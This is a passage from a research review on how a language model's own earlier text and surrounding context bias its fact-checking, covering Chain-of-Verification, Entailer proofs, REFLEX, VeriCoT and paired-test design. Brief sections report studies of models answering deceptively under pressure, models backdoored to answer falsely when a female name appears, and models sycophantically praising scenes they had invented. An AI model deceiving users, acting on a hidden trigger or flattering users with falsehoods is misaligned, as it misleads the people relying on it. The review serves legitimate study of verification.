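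Chakrabarti concludes that mistakes snowball faster in bigger models, but this depends on how the effect is measured. The rate of false claims is higher after a false claim than after a true one, by 6 percentage points in the smallest model and 20 or 21 in the other three. In log-odds, the gap is 0.34 in the smallest model and 0.83, 0.85 and 0.90 in the others. Above 1.7 billion parameters, the relative risk rises mostly because the models make fewer false claims after true ones. The largest model also made the fewest false claims after both true and false claims.

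Semantic entropy measures a model's uncertainty by how much the meaning varies across several sampled versions of an answer. It was 28 to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in an answer. A checker that relied on it would be more likely to miss the later errors, which were nearly four times as common.

### Hiding the draft from the checker

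If a model's draft biases its checks, hiding the draft should make them more accurate. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested this with a method that has four steps:

1. The model writes a draft answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It writes a final answer, using the draft and the results of the checks.

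If the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York City, the model might generate a question about where she was born, answer "Chicago", and leave her out of the final list.

The forms of the method differ mainly in what the model's context contains during the third step. In the joint form, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in context. The two-step form leaves out the draft but keeps all the questions in one prompt. The factored form isolates each check by giving every question its own prompt. A fourth form also explicitly compares each isolated answer with the draft.

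The results below are for Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. The list scores are the share of listed items that were correct, and the biography score is the share of facts that an automatic checker found supported.

| Form | People by profession and birthplace | Wikipedia category lists | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | – |
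| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factored, with comparison | – | – | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft raised the two list scores by 7 and 6 points. Also separating the questions from one another lowered one score by 4 points and raised the other by 1, but with only 56 and 55 test questions, these differences could easily be chance. The draft seems to do more harm than the other questions and answers.

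Verification improved the lists mainly by making them shorter. On the first task, the two-step form reduced the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but also reduced right names from 0.59 to 0.38.

The wording of the checks also mattered. In the factored form, open questions scored 22% on the category lists, against 19% for yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained. Unlike "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", the question "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" repeats the draft's claim in the fresh prompt, so the draft can still influence the verdict even when the model no longer sees it.

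The comparison step produced the largest gain on biographies, nearly 8 points, so the draft is useful once the model has an independent answer to compare it with. But the question has to match the claim. In one of the paper's examples, the draft mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845, the question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. The paper treats the two dates as inconsistent, but both are right because they belong to different events.

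*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to check themselves in a similar way. In the training examples, the model answers a question, answers a related test question with its first answer hidden, and then declines to answer if the results conflict. With one version of this training, Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers to trivia questions fell from 22.0% to 9.7% of the total, while its right answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.3%. However, the trained model writes the whole sequence as one text, so its first answer is visible when it checks itself.

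### Reviewing in the same session or a new one

Starting a new session also helps when a model reviews a complete piece of work. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) summarises an experiment from *Cross-Context Review* (2026) in which a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6% at finding errors, compared with 24.6% for the session that had produced the work. F1 combines the share of real errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. A second review in the original session brought no clear benefit, so the fresh session's advantage doesn't come from reviewing the work an extra time. Both scores are low, so most of what limits such reviews must be something other than the choice of session.

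*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) varied only the apparent source of an error. Models often left a mistake in place when it was in their own output but corrected the same mistake when it came from outside. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after the mistake could prompt a correction, which suggests the models could fix it but tended to continue without doing so.

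A wrong answer can also mislead a model when it is only presented as the model's own. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on difficult multiple-choice science questions after showing them mistakes attributed to a user or to the assistant. The researchers picked these mistakes at random from the wrong options, so the models might not have made them unprompted. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated a mistake from the context, though some would have done so by chance because each question has few wrong options. The models also became more confident after seeing earlier answers, including wrong ones.

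### When seeing other answers helps

A model's earlier text can also improve its verdicts. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic's models answer questions and then judge whether a particular answer was true. The basic prompt contained only the question and the proposed answer, while another version also listed five answers the model had given in separate attempts. When the question was who the third president of the United States was, the list was James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington, and the model had to judge whether "James Monroe" was correct.

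Seeing the list clearly improved verdicts on short answers, such as trivia and arithmetic, but helped less with computer programs and worked solutions to maths problems. The researchers scored each verdict by the squared difference between the model's probability that the answer was correct and the truth (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower scores are better. For a wrong answer, a probability of 0.9 scores 0.81 and a probability of 0.2 scores 0.04.

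The list probably helps because its items disagree. Five separate attempts show the model several possible answers and how often it gives each, whereas a draft commits it to one. Jefferson appears twice here, which is weak evidence for that answer. The model also produced each attempt without seeing the others, much as a model using the factored form of Chain-of-Verification answers each question separately before comparing anything. If most attempts contained the same misconception, the list would presumably make the verdict worse.

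Models were also worse at judging their own answers than answers written by people. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's answers tend to be ones it rates as plausible, so its mistakes are close to the line between what it would accept and what it would reject. Checking the answers in a fresh prompt doesn't change this.

### Removing the instruction behind an answer

A model sometimes writes something false because of an instruction rather than an early mistake. In *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), models rated each of their answers for belief, meaning how likely it was to be true, and commitment, meaning how firmly they could defend it if challenged. The researchers then gave each model the question and its unchanged answer in a fresh prompt, without the original instruction or ratings, and asked it to rate its belief again.

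Some scenarios led the model to answer deceptively without asking for a falsehood, by putting it under pressure or giving it a conflicting goal. In the fresh prompt, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash gave these answers an average belief of 0.16 to 0.56, depending on the model and test, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for other answers. When the original instruction had asked for a falsehood, belief on two of the tests typically rose once that instruction was removed, but only to between 0.07 and 0.27, so the models still rated the answers as probably false.

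Commitment was much easier to change than belief. On one test, an instruction to sound as certain as possible raised Qwen's average commitment to its false answers from 0.44 to 0.85, while its belief in them stayed below 0.1. A checker should ask whether a claim is true, because asking whether the model stands by it may measure commitment instead.

These results are compatible with GPT-4's false factorisation. Asad and colleagues asked directly how likely an answer was to be true. Zhang and colleagues never asked GPT-4 this in the original conversation, so it might have rejected its factorisation there too.

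### Nudging a model with its own false claims

A model can reject a claim in isolation and then go along with it when a user brings it up. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three stages. Five models each wrote two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 films and 1,000 novels. They then judged the statements without seeing which ones they had written as true. In the last stage, a user presented the false ones as favourite scenes.

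| Model | Judged its own film statements correctly | Accepted its own false scenes from a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 13.3% |
| Grok 4 | 97.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4% | Very few |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91.7% | 64.6% |

Most of the false scenes that models accepted were ones they had rejected in the second stage. DeepSeek had made up a scene in *The Shawshank Redemption* in which Red tries to escape in a laundry truck. When the user mentioned it, DeepSeek called it "gut-wrenching" and explained why it was so powerful.

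A model's accuracy in isolation was a poor predictor of how often it accepted its own false scenes in conversation. Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek scored within about a point of one another in isolation on the pooled film statements from all five models, but in conversation Gemini and DeepSeek accepted their own false scenes more than five times as often as Grok did.

The final stage didn't ask for a truth verdict, and a model may have been playing along with a fan. The study also had no independent record of what happens in each film, so when a model's answers conflicted, Dutta and colleagues couldn't be sure which was wrong. But the five models' isolated verdicts agreed strongly, so most were probably right.

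### Whether reasoning models escape their earlier text

Reasoning models can check their work before answering, which should reduce the effect of an early mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives good evidence that it can. On long tasks, models without reasoning, even large ones, made more mistakes as the researchers put more wrong answers into their history. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were no less accurate at the hundredth turn, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

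Reasoning helps less when the mistake is in the reasoning itself. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that large models identified unhelpful thoughts almost perfectly when asked to judge them, but struggled to recover when the researchers inserted the same thoughts into their reasoning. In 29 of the 30 failures examined, the model reconsidered at least once, but it only rechecked details within the wrong line of thought and never identified the problem it was solving as irrelevant.

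How well reasoning models recover also depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered from failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tests that reward step-by-step work. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the ordinary models recovered more often and were more accurate (58.4% against 54.1%).

Extra text in the prompt can weaken this ability to recover. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), the extra text made reasoning shorter and self-checks rarer. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the reasoning improved accuracy, and this worked better with the extra text removed. Even a reasoning model may therefore check a claim more thoroughly in a short, fresh prompt.

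Reasoning also did little to stop models from accepting a user's false suggestion. Dutta and colleagues asked about a Hitler reference in each of about 1,000 films, only about 12% of which mention Hitler. DeepSeek's reasoning model confirmed a reference in 58.5% of the films, and its ordinary chat model did so in 44.9%.

### Errors that remain in a fresh context

A fresh context removes the draft, the first "Yes" or "No" and the instruction that led to a false answer, but it doesn't give the model any new facts. GPT-4 said that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College, which he never did. In a separate session, it repeated the claim and added that he graduated in 1917, so the error came from the model and not just from the first conversation.

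Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training makes some errors unavoidable, because a model will sometimes produce a false statement it can't distinguish from a fact. Most tests then reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, so later training does little to discourage guessing. When the same model checks a claim without its earlier text, it still has the same gaps, and "I don't know" may be the best verdict it can give.

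Training can also tie an error to a cue. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a message contained a female name. The models answered at least 90% of questions correctly when the message had no such name. When it did, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-72B gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. A fresh prompt without the name might restore the right verdict, although the study didn't test this. If the name is part of the statement being checked, the fresh prompt will still contain it.

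Repeating a check that leaves out the earlier text is unlikely to expose an error that the model has learned. *More Rounds, More Noise* found that one review in a fresh session worked best and further rounds added nothing. If a claim passes one such review but still seems doubtful, it needs evidence from outside the model, such as a search result or a calculation.

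## Checking a premise alone and inside its proof

A proof written in ordinary sentences raises the same problem as a draft. The sentences around a premise may supply meaning that it lacks on its own, but they may also make a false premise seem more plausible.

### How Entailer scores a proof

Entailer, which produced the proofs about the belt buckle and the six-legged rabbit, is a model with 11 billion parameters that Tafjord and colleagues trained to do three jobs. It writes premises for a hypothesis, scores how likely a statement is to be true, and scores whether a set of premises would establish a hypothesis. Given a multiple-choice question, it turns each option into a hypothesis and then searches for proofs:

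1. Write several sets of premises for the hypothesis (six, in the most thorough setting).
2. Score each premise from 0 to 1.
3. Score the inference from the premises to the hypothesis.
4. Discard any set in which one of these scores is below 0.5.
5. Multiply the scores in each remaining set, and keep the set with the highest product.
6. Try to prove each premise in the same way. Keep the longer proof only if it scores higher than the premise's own direct score.

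The system then gives the answer with the best proof. For a single step with two premises, the calculation is

proof score = s(premise 1) × s(premise 2) × s(inference)

A proof can score higher than a direct verdict when the model gives the premises higher scores than the conclusion. Entailer gave an uncertain score to "a suit of armour conducts electricity", but high scores to "a suit of armour is made of metal" and "metals conduct electricity". A proof adds nothing for "Jupiter is the largest planet in the Solar System", because the model already gives that statement a high score.

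Entailer can score a premise in four input formats: alone, with the question and proposed answer, with a context of related sentences, or with all of these. In training, the context often included sentences from the correct proof. A premise could therefore appear next to the other premises of the same step, or even next to a copy of itself, which may have taught the model to favour statements that match their context. Tafjord and colleagues left the context out of their experiments and did not report how much a premise's score changes between formats.

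Some of the training labels also came from people who saw the surrounding proof. Crowdworkers marked more than 7,000 premises as true or false on a page that also showed the science question, the system's answer and its reasoning. They were told that the answer was wrong, which could have made them stricter about the premises.

### When neighbouring premises raise the score

A small rise in each premise's score can change whether Entailer adopts a proof. In this invented example, the statement to be proved has a direct score of 0.60, so Entailer would adopt a proof of it only if the proof scored above 0.60.

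| How the checker scores the premises | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Inference | Proof score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.456 | Rejected |
| Inside the proof | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.684 | Accepted |

Context shifts the two premises' scores by 0.98 and 0.81 in log-odds. Both premises score above 0.5 whether checked alone or inside the proof, so neither verdict flips, but the proof score rises by half.

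Searching through many proofs also makes the system more likely to accept a false hypothesis. Suppose every proof of a false hypothesis needs one false premise, and the scorer wrongly passes such a premise 20% of the time. If the system tries six proofs and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one proof passes is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. If seeing the rest of the proof raises the error rate to 30%, the chance rises to 88%.

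The system also picks the proof with the highest product, so it favours proofs whose scores happen to be too high. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it. The effect is probably weaker in practice than in this calculation, because six proofs from one model often share the same mistake, which doesn't get a new chance to pass each time it is repeated.

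Search also helps find sound proofs. In Tafjord and colleagues' tests, choosing the best of six top-level proofs was always slightly more accurate than taking the first. A sensible precaution would be to keep the search and then have a different model rescore the winning proof's premises.

### How many accepted premises were true

Tafjord and colleagues asked six annotators to assess Entailer's proofs of 100 correct answers. The annotators judged about 90% of the premises correct, marked only one as incorrect, and were unsure about the rest, mostly because the statements were vague. Because these proofs all led to correct answers, the 90% figure probably overstates how reliable the premises are in general.

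The researchers also examined 51 questions, out of 500, that Entailer answered wrongly although the same model's direct answer was right. False beliefs caused 33% of these failures, faulty reasoning caused 47%, and flawed questions caused 20%. One proof included the premise that as water becomes scarce in a desert, plants "are forced to grow closer together to conserve water". Entailer scored each premise without the rest of the proof, so neighbouring premises can't explain why it accepted this one.

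Entailer also assumes that the model's beliefs are generally consistent. Tafjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes accepts contradictory statements, which makes it unclear what it believes. A premise that scores 0.9 is poor support for a conclusion if the premise's negation also scores 0.9, and Entailer doesn't check for this.

### Adding corrections and earlier answers

Some systems deliberately add context when they check a claim. In a hypothetical conversation that Tafjord and colleagues describe, Entailer concludes that a magnet can attract a penny because pennies are made of copper and copper is magnetic. The user replies that copper isn't magnetic. Entailer adds this sentence to the context, tries again, and concludes that a magnet can't attract a penny.

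Here the context is supposed to override the model's verdict. But if the new proof uses "Copper is not magnetic" as a premise, the model's agreement with that premise is no longer independent evidence, because the user has just supplied it.

*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a system built around this idea. It stores users' corrections, retrieves up to five that share words with a new question, and adds them to the prompt. With simulated corrections, its accuracy on 500 elementary science questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0%, a net gain of 22 answers. Since 74 answers changed from wrong to right, about 52 must have changed from right to wrong. In a sample of 50 of the improved answers, 12 relied on an irrelevant fact and an incoherent proof that happened to favour the right option.

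In a smaller trial, eight people each corrected TeachMe on five questions. On 26 other questions per person, 41 answers in total became right and 7 became wrong. One of the 7 was about which animal uses gills to breathe water. TeachMe had correctly chosen salmon, but a proof for penguins scored almost as high. It then retrieved a user's statement that animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate, which changed the verification scores just enough to put penguins first. An irrelevant sentence can therefore change which proof scores highest when two are close.

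The BeliefBank system of Kassner and colleagues adds the model's earlier answers to the prompt. These are already available but may be wrong. They tested the system on simple statements about 85 animals and plants, adding three earlier beliefs to each prompt. In this table, consistency is the share of applicable rules, such as "a dog has a tail", that the system's answers satisfy. F1 combines the share of true statements the system accepted with the share of accepted statements that were true.

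| Beliefs added to the prompt | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Random beliefs about other animals or plants | About 72% | About 74% |
| Random beliefs about the same animal or plant | 77.8% | 72.3% |
| Beliefs most likely to clash with a wrong answer | 79.5% | 81.0% |

Beliefs about other subjects made no significant difference, so the improvement came from the content of the added sentences, not simply from the extra text. Without added beliefs, the model accepted about 98% of the true statements, but it also accepted many false ones, such as that a poodle is a bathroom. Only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true.

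BeliefBank also differs from a proof in how it chose the most useful beliefs. It looked for beliefs that would conflict with a "yes" and beliefs that would conflict with a "no", and used the strongest of either kind, whereas a proof's premises all favour one side. Even so, a mistaken belief could spread. The model accepted "A poodle is a dog" without context, but seeing its own mistaken denial that a poodle is a mammal made it reject the statement.

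### Separate verdicts, reconciled afterwards

Another option is to have the model judge each premise separately and compare the verdicts afterward. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) does this with a system called REFLEX, which uses Entailer to score each statement, its negation and each inference, then links them in a graph. A separate program, which isn't a language model, looks for a way to remove the contradictions by reversing verdicts or dropping inferences, keeping the model's total confidence in whatever it changes as low as possible.

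In one example, the model accepted "Heating ice will cause the ice to melt" and "Melting will result in a puddle", and accepted that these imply "Heating ice will leave a puddle", but it rejected that conclusion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its confidence was 0.95 in each premise, 0.90 in the inference and 0.60 in the rejection. The program would reverse the rejection, because the model was least confident in it. If the model had been 0.97 confident in the rejection, the program would have given up the inference instead.

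| Test set | Consistency, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% → 95.9% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% → 96.6% | 80.2% → 80.0% |

The gain in consistency is unsurprising, because REFLEX searches for consistent verdicts. Accuracy is the better test, and it barely changed. REFLEX can reverse a correct verdict that conflicts with the model's confident mistakes. In one example, the model correctly labeled as false the claim that river deltas could always provide fresh water. REFLEX reversed that verdict because the model had also labeled as true the claims that a river delta is a water reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water.

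Still, this design separates the logical effect of a neighbouring premise from the effect of its wording or tone, which an ordinary in-context check mixes together. The premise can change a verdict only through an explicit logical link, and a user can see which link changed the verdict and whether it makes sense.

### A judge that sees the step being defended

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks a model's written reasoning by translating each step into formal logic and using a solver to test whether it follows from what came before. If a step doesn't follow, a language model supplies the missing premises. A language model can then judge those premises.

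If a premise comes from a document, the judge is given both and decides whether the document supports the premise. For a common-sense premise, the judge is given the context and the reasoning step that the premise is meant to support, and decides whether the premise is "acceptable". This check differs from Entailer's isolated score because the judge's input includes what the premise is used for.

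| Judge's verdict | Tax law | Biomedicine | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document supports the premise | 93.5% | 87.3% | 96.4% |
| Common-sense premise is acceptable | 83.9% | 93.0% | 90.5% |
| Common-sense premise is necessary | 77.0% | 81.1% | 77.4% |

Feng and colleagues take these rates as evidence that the premises are good. But the rates measure how often a model approved a premise, not how often it was right, and a lenient judge would produce high rates too. They don't compare the model's verdicts with human verdicts or with those of a judge that saw the premise alone.

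The judge needs context to assess some premises. In one of the tax-law examples, the system supplied the premise that anyone who performs agricultural labour is covered by section 3306(c)(1). Nobody could assess that without the statute, and according to the question, the section does apply to agricultural labour. But the reasoning step, that the section "covers all agricultural labor", is nearly the same claim as the premise, so showing it to the judge adds no evidence and may make the premise seem more acceptable. A safer design would give the judge the statute and withhold the step. To decide whether the premise is necessary, however, the judge does need to see the step.

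VeriCoT's solver can also find contradictions between premises that could each pass an isolated check. In a biomedical example, it found a conflict among three claims: one type of cell channel admits only molecules up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), large therapeutic molecules weigh more than that, and, according to the reasoning being checked, those molecules pass through the channel. This is a strong argument for checking premises together, but it doesn't require a language model to judge their truth together.

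### Several premises in one prompt

Asking for verdicts on all the premises in one prompt saves time and money, since the model reads the instructions only once. But the later verdicts then also depend on the other premises and the model's earlier verdicts. Those earlier verdicts can act like solved examples and introduce the same biases.

*Judged in Company* (2026) examines how verdicts depend on the other items in a batch. It notes that earlier studies of batch prompting measured average accuracy, not whether individual decisions changed. These two measures can differ widely, as TeachMe's results show.

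*AMEL* (2026) tested the effect of order by having three small models judge items one after another in the same conversation. In one order, clearly positive items came first, then ambiguous ones, then clearly negative ones. The probability of a "no" rose from 0.07 at the third item to 1.0 by the fourteenth and stayed there. Each verdict may have reinforced the next, but the clearly negative items began at about the fourteenth position, so a model that judged every item in a fresh prompt might have produced much the same pattern.

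The study found no significant drift when it mixed positive and negative items. This suggests that mixing is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that the verdicts were independent. A "yes" could still make the next "yes" more likely, and such effects would largely cancel out over a mixed sequence. The test also covered only about 21 positions, so it could easily have missed a modest drift.

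A checker can reduce the effect of order by judging the same premises in several orders and taking a vote, as a method called BatchPrompt does. Four premises can appear in 24 orders, so the checker would have to use a few random ones. But voting doesn't remove the influence the premises have on each other, because every order contains the same ones. If "Old leaves fall in autumn" changes how the model reads "New leaves begin to grow", it may do so in every order.

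*Judged in Company* also describes an alternative from earlier work, in which developers restrict a model's attention so that each item draws only on the shared instructions and its own words. Each premise then gets something close to an isolated check, and the model processes the instructions only once. This requires access to the model's internal workings, which users of most commercial models don't have.

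### Rewriting a premise so that it stands alone

Checking a premise in isolation is fair only if it means the same thing there as it does in its proof. "New leaves begin to grow" fails this condition because, on its own, it doesn't specify the season. Similarly, the truth of "A penny is made of copper" depends on which penny is meant, since British pennies minted since 1992 are copper-plated steel.

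Decontextualisation means rewriting a sentence so that it keeps its meaning without the surrounding text. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) require the rewritten sentence to identify the people, events and conditions that the original was about, and to add as little else as possible. To limit what is added, they suggest choosing the version that the most documents would support. If "Jason Martin, a rugby player" and "Jason Martin, a former player for North Queensland Cowboys" both identify the same man, the first is better because more sources will mention rugby than the club.

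A test of three rewriting methods used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, such as a swimmer and a footballer both called Dick Hanley. An automatic checker compared each claim with documents about everyone of that name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's document.

| Version of the claim | All claims | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Average length |
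|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rewritten | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 words |
| Simple rewriting prompt | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 words |
| SAFE, a more cautious prompt | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 9.9 words |
| Gunjal and Durrett's method | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 words |

Rewriting improved accuracy by 5 to 8 points, and the gain on unsupported claims was larger. Even with the best method, the checker got only 39% of the unsupported claims right. This checker compared claims with documents rather than relying on a model's memory, so the size of the gain may not carry over to truth verdicts.

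Rewriting can also add too much. Suppose "The album was released in 2018" becomes "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". If the album isn't a compilation, or the evidence doesn't show that it is, the checker may reject the sentence even though the date is right. In a separate test on 812 claims, Gunjal and Durrett found that such unnecessary additions turned a supported claim into an unsupported one in 1.7% of cases with the SAFE prompt and 9.6% with the simple one. But the more cautious SAFE prompt left more claims ambiguous. When the researchers examined 25 rewritten claims from each method, 76% were still ambiguous with SAFE, compared with 28% with the simple prompt and 24% with their own method.

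Later work offers ways to decide when rewriting is necessary. A prompt in *TriQua* (2026) has a model play a "naive reader" who sees only the claim and looks for words that point outside it, such as "she" or "this". This would catch a missing name but could easily miss "New leaves begin to grow", which contains no such word. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes a more direct test, in which missing context matters only if including it would change the verdict. By this test, the leaf premise needs rewriting, because adding "in autumn" makes it false.

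That test is harder to use when a language model gives the verdict. A changed verdict might mean that the context clarified the claim, or that it swayed the model. It helps to add the missing detail to the sentence and check the new sentence alone, because the prompt then contains the detail but not the argument around it.

*DnDScore* (2024) gives the checker both the original claim and the rewritten one, and marks which it should judge. This changed whether some claims passed, compared with the usual method of judging extracted claims by themselves. The method is designed to avoid a form of double counting, in which rewriting adds the same true detail to many claims and the checker gives credit for it each time.

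Some premises can't be rewritten to stand alone. The pipeline in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) can return "Cannot be decontextualized" instead of guessing what a sentence refers to. A premise checker should have that option too, because if it invented the missing detail, it would give a definite verdict on a claim that nobody made.

In a proof, the rewriter must also avoid correcting the premise. "Animals have six legs" is false, but a helpful model might change it to "Some animals have six legs", which is true. The new premise would pass, but it no longer supports the conclusion that a rabbit has six legs. The checker should score the inference again with the rewritten premises. If it keeps the old inference score, it could accept a proof that combines a true premise with an inference that was valid only for the false one.

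### A paired test

Judging the same premises both alone and inside the proof is the most direct way to find out how much the proof changes their verdicts. The Entailer and VeriCoT papers don't report this comparison, and DnDScore compares claims extracted from long answers, not the premises of a proof. Schouten and colleagues' tests with truth probes come close, but they measured how premises affect a hypothesis, not how premises affect one another.

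A paired test would put each premise through four conditions, with the same instruction each time:

| Condition | Text shown with the premise | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | – | – |
| Unrelated | Sentences of similar length from another proof | Alone | The effect of having any extra text |
| Siblings | The other premises of the same step | Unrelated | The effect of what those premises say |
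| Siblings and hypothesis | The other premises and the conclusion | Siblings | The effect of knowing what the premise is for |

Experimenters should first rewrite the premises to stand alone, so that a change in meaning isn't mistaken for a change in judgment. The instruction should ask whether each statement is true in the real world, since a model might otherwise accept the proof's claims for the sake of argument. The set should include false premises from plausible proofs of false hypotheses, because a checker most needs to catch these. Recording probabilities as well as yes-or-no verdicts would reveal shifts like those in the example with 0.60 and 0.80.

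Suppose the test covers 200 premises and gives these results:

| | "Yes" inside the proof | "No" inside the proof | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" alone | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| "No" alone | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Forty verdicts flip, or 20%. Acceptance rises from 60% to 70%, because 30 premises change to "yes" and only 10 change to "no". McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether flips go in one direction more often than chance would explain:

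χ² = (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

If flips in both directions were equally likely, a value this large would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The test ignores the 160 verdicts that stayed the same. It also measures only the direction of the flips, so twenty flips each way would give a score of zero, even though the proof had changed just as many verdicts.

Some flips would happen even without any context, as they did when Linzmayer and Elhadad repeated their medical questions. The experimenters should repeat the isolated check to measure this variation. Random variation alone would produce roughly equal numbers of flips in each direction, so it could explain many of the 40 flips but not why 30 went one way and 10 the other.

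Verdicts on premises from the same proof also tend to flip together, so 200 premises provide less information than 200 independent observations. One remedy is to repeatedly draw random samples of whole proofs and measure how much the result varies.

A rise in acceptance doesn't show whether the verdicts became more accurate, so the test also needs reliable labels of which premises are true. Suppose that 12 of the 30 newly accepted premises are true and 18 are false, and that 6 of the 10 newly rejected ones are true and 4 are false. The proof has then corrected 16 verdicts (12 + 4) and spoiled 24 (18 + 6), which lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points. McNemar's test gives (24 − 16)² / 40 = 1.6, so chance could easily produce a difference this large. The experimenters could be confident that the proof made the model more willing to accept premises, but they would need a larger sample to tell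 whether it made the model less accurate.

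## How much of a reasoning chain a checker should see

A proof can fail even when every premise passes an isolated check, because the conclusion may not follow from the premises. Entailer therefore scores each inference separately. A checker needs to see an inference's premises to score it, but in a long chain of reasoning, most earlier steps may be irrelevant to that inference, and some may be wrong.

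### Truth and validity

A step is true if what it states is the case, and valid if it follows from its premises, whether or not those are true. Take a word problem in which a box of 12 pens costs £24, Mia buys four boxes and gives away 10 pens, and the question is what the remaining pens cost her. Suppose a model answers in four steps and starts with a multiplication error:

| Step | Relies on | True? | Valid? |
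|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mia buys 4 × 12 = 46 pens. | The question | No (48) | No |
| 2. Each pen costs £24 / 12 = £2. | The question | Yes | Yes |
| 3. After giving away 10, she has 46 − 10 = 36 pens. | The question, step 1 | No (38) | Yes |
| 4. Those pens cost 36 × £2 = £72. | Steps 2 and 3 | No (£76) | Yes |

Only step 1 contains a mistake of its own, but steps 3 and 4 are also wrong because they rely on it. A truth check should reject all three, which shows which results not to use, while a validity check should reject only step 1, which shows where to make the repair. A step can also be true but invalid. If step 3 had given the right number, 38, it wouldn't have followed from step 1.

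Some methods don't need a rule for inherited errors. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) defines a checker as correct if its verdicts are right up to the first faulty step, and allows any verdict after that.

### What goes wrong with the whole chain in view

If a checker sees all four steps, "Is step 3 correct?" could mean either "Is it true?" or "Does it follow from the earlier steps?" A checker that accepts step 1 may call step 3 true because the numbers agree. One that detects the multiplication error may reject step 3 even though the subtraction is correct. This resembles snowballing, except that the early mistake affects the checker's verdict as well as the author's next claim.

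The checker may also blame the wrong step. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first step a checker rejects may be where an error becomes visible rather than where it began. For example, a checker might accept 46 without multiplying, then notice at step 4 that four boxes cost £96 and ten pens £20, which leaves £76.

When a wrong step reads smoothly, a model may accept it without working through the inference. *C2-Faith* (2026) altered steps in reasoning chains and examined how o4-mini explained its verdicts. o4-mini tended to write that a step "does not follow" or contradicted something earlier when it caught an alteration, and used phrases such as "a valid next step" when it missed one. It missed alterations more often in steps full of procedural words like "let" and "substitute", and caught them more often in steps with concrete mathematical expressions.

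### Citing the premises of each step

In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) showed the checker only the step being checked and the statements it cites. In their Natural Program format, the model numbers the facts in the question and begins each step with the numbers of the facts and earlier steps it uses. For step 4 of the pen problem, the checker would see steps 2 and 3, step 4 itself, and an instruction to double-check the reasoning and end with "yes" or "no". A chain passes only if all its steps pass.

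They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on six datasets, with 50 valid and 50 faulty examples from each:

| What the checker sees | Solved examples in the prompt | Valid reasoning accepted | Faulty reasoning caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole chain at once | 2 | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step and everything before it | 1 | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step and its cited premises | 1 | 85% | 54% | 69% |
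| One step and its cited premises | 0 | 75% | 31% | 53% |

When the model saw the whole reasoning chain, it approved almost everything. It was far more critical when it checked one step at a time, and hiding the irrelevant statements then raised average accuracy by 12 points. But removing the solved example from the prompt lowered accuracy by 16 points, so hiding statements helped only when the model also had an example of how to check.

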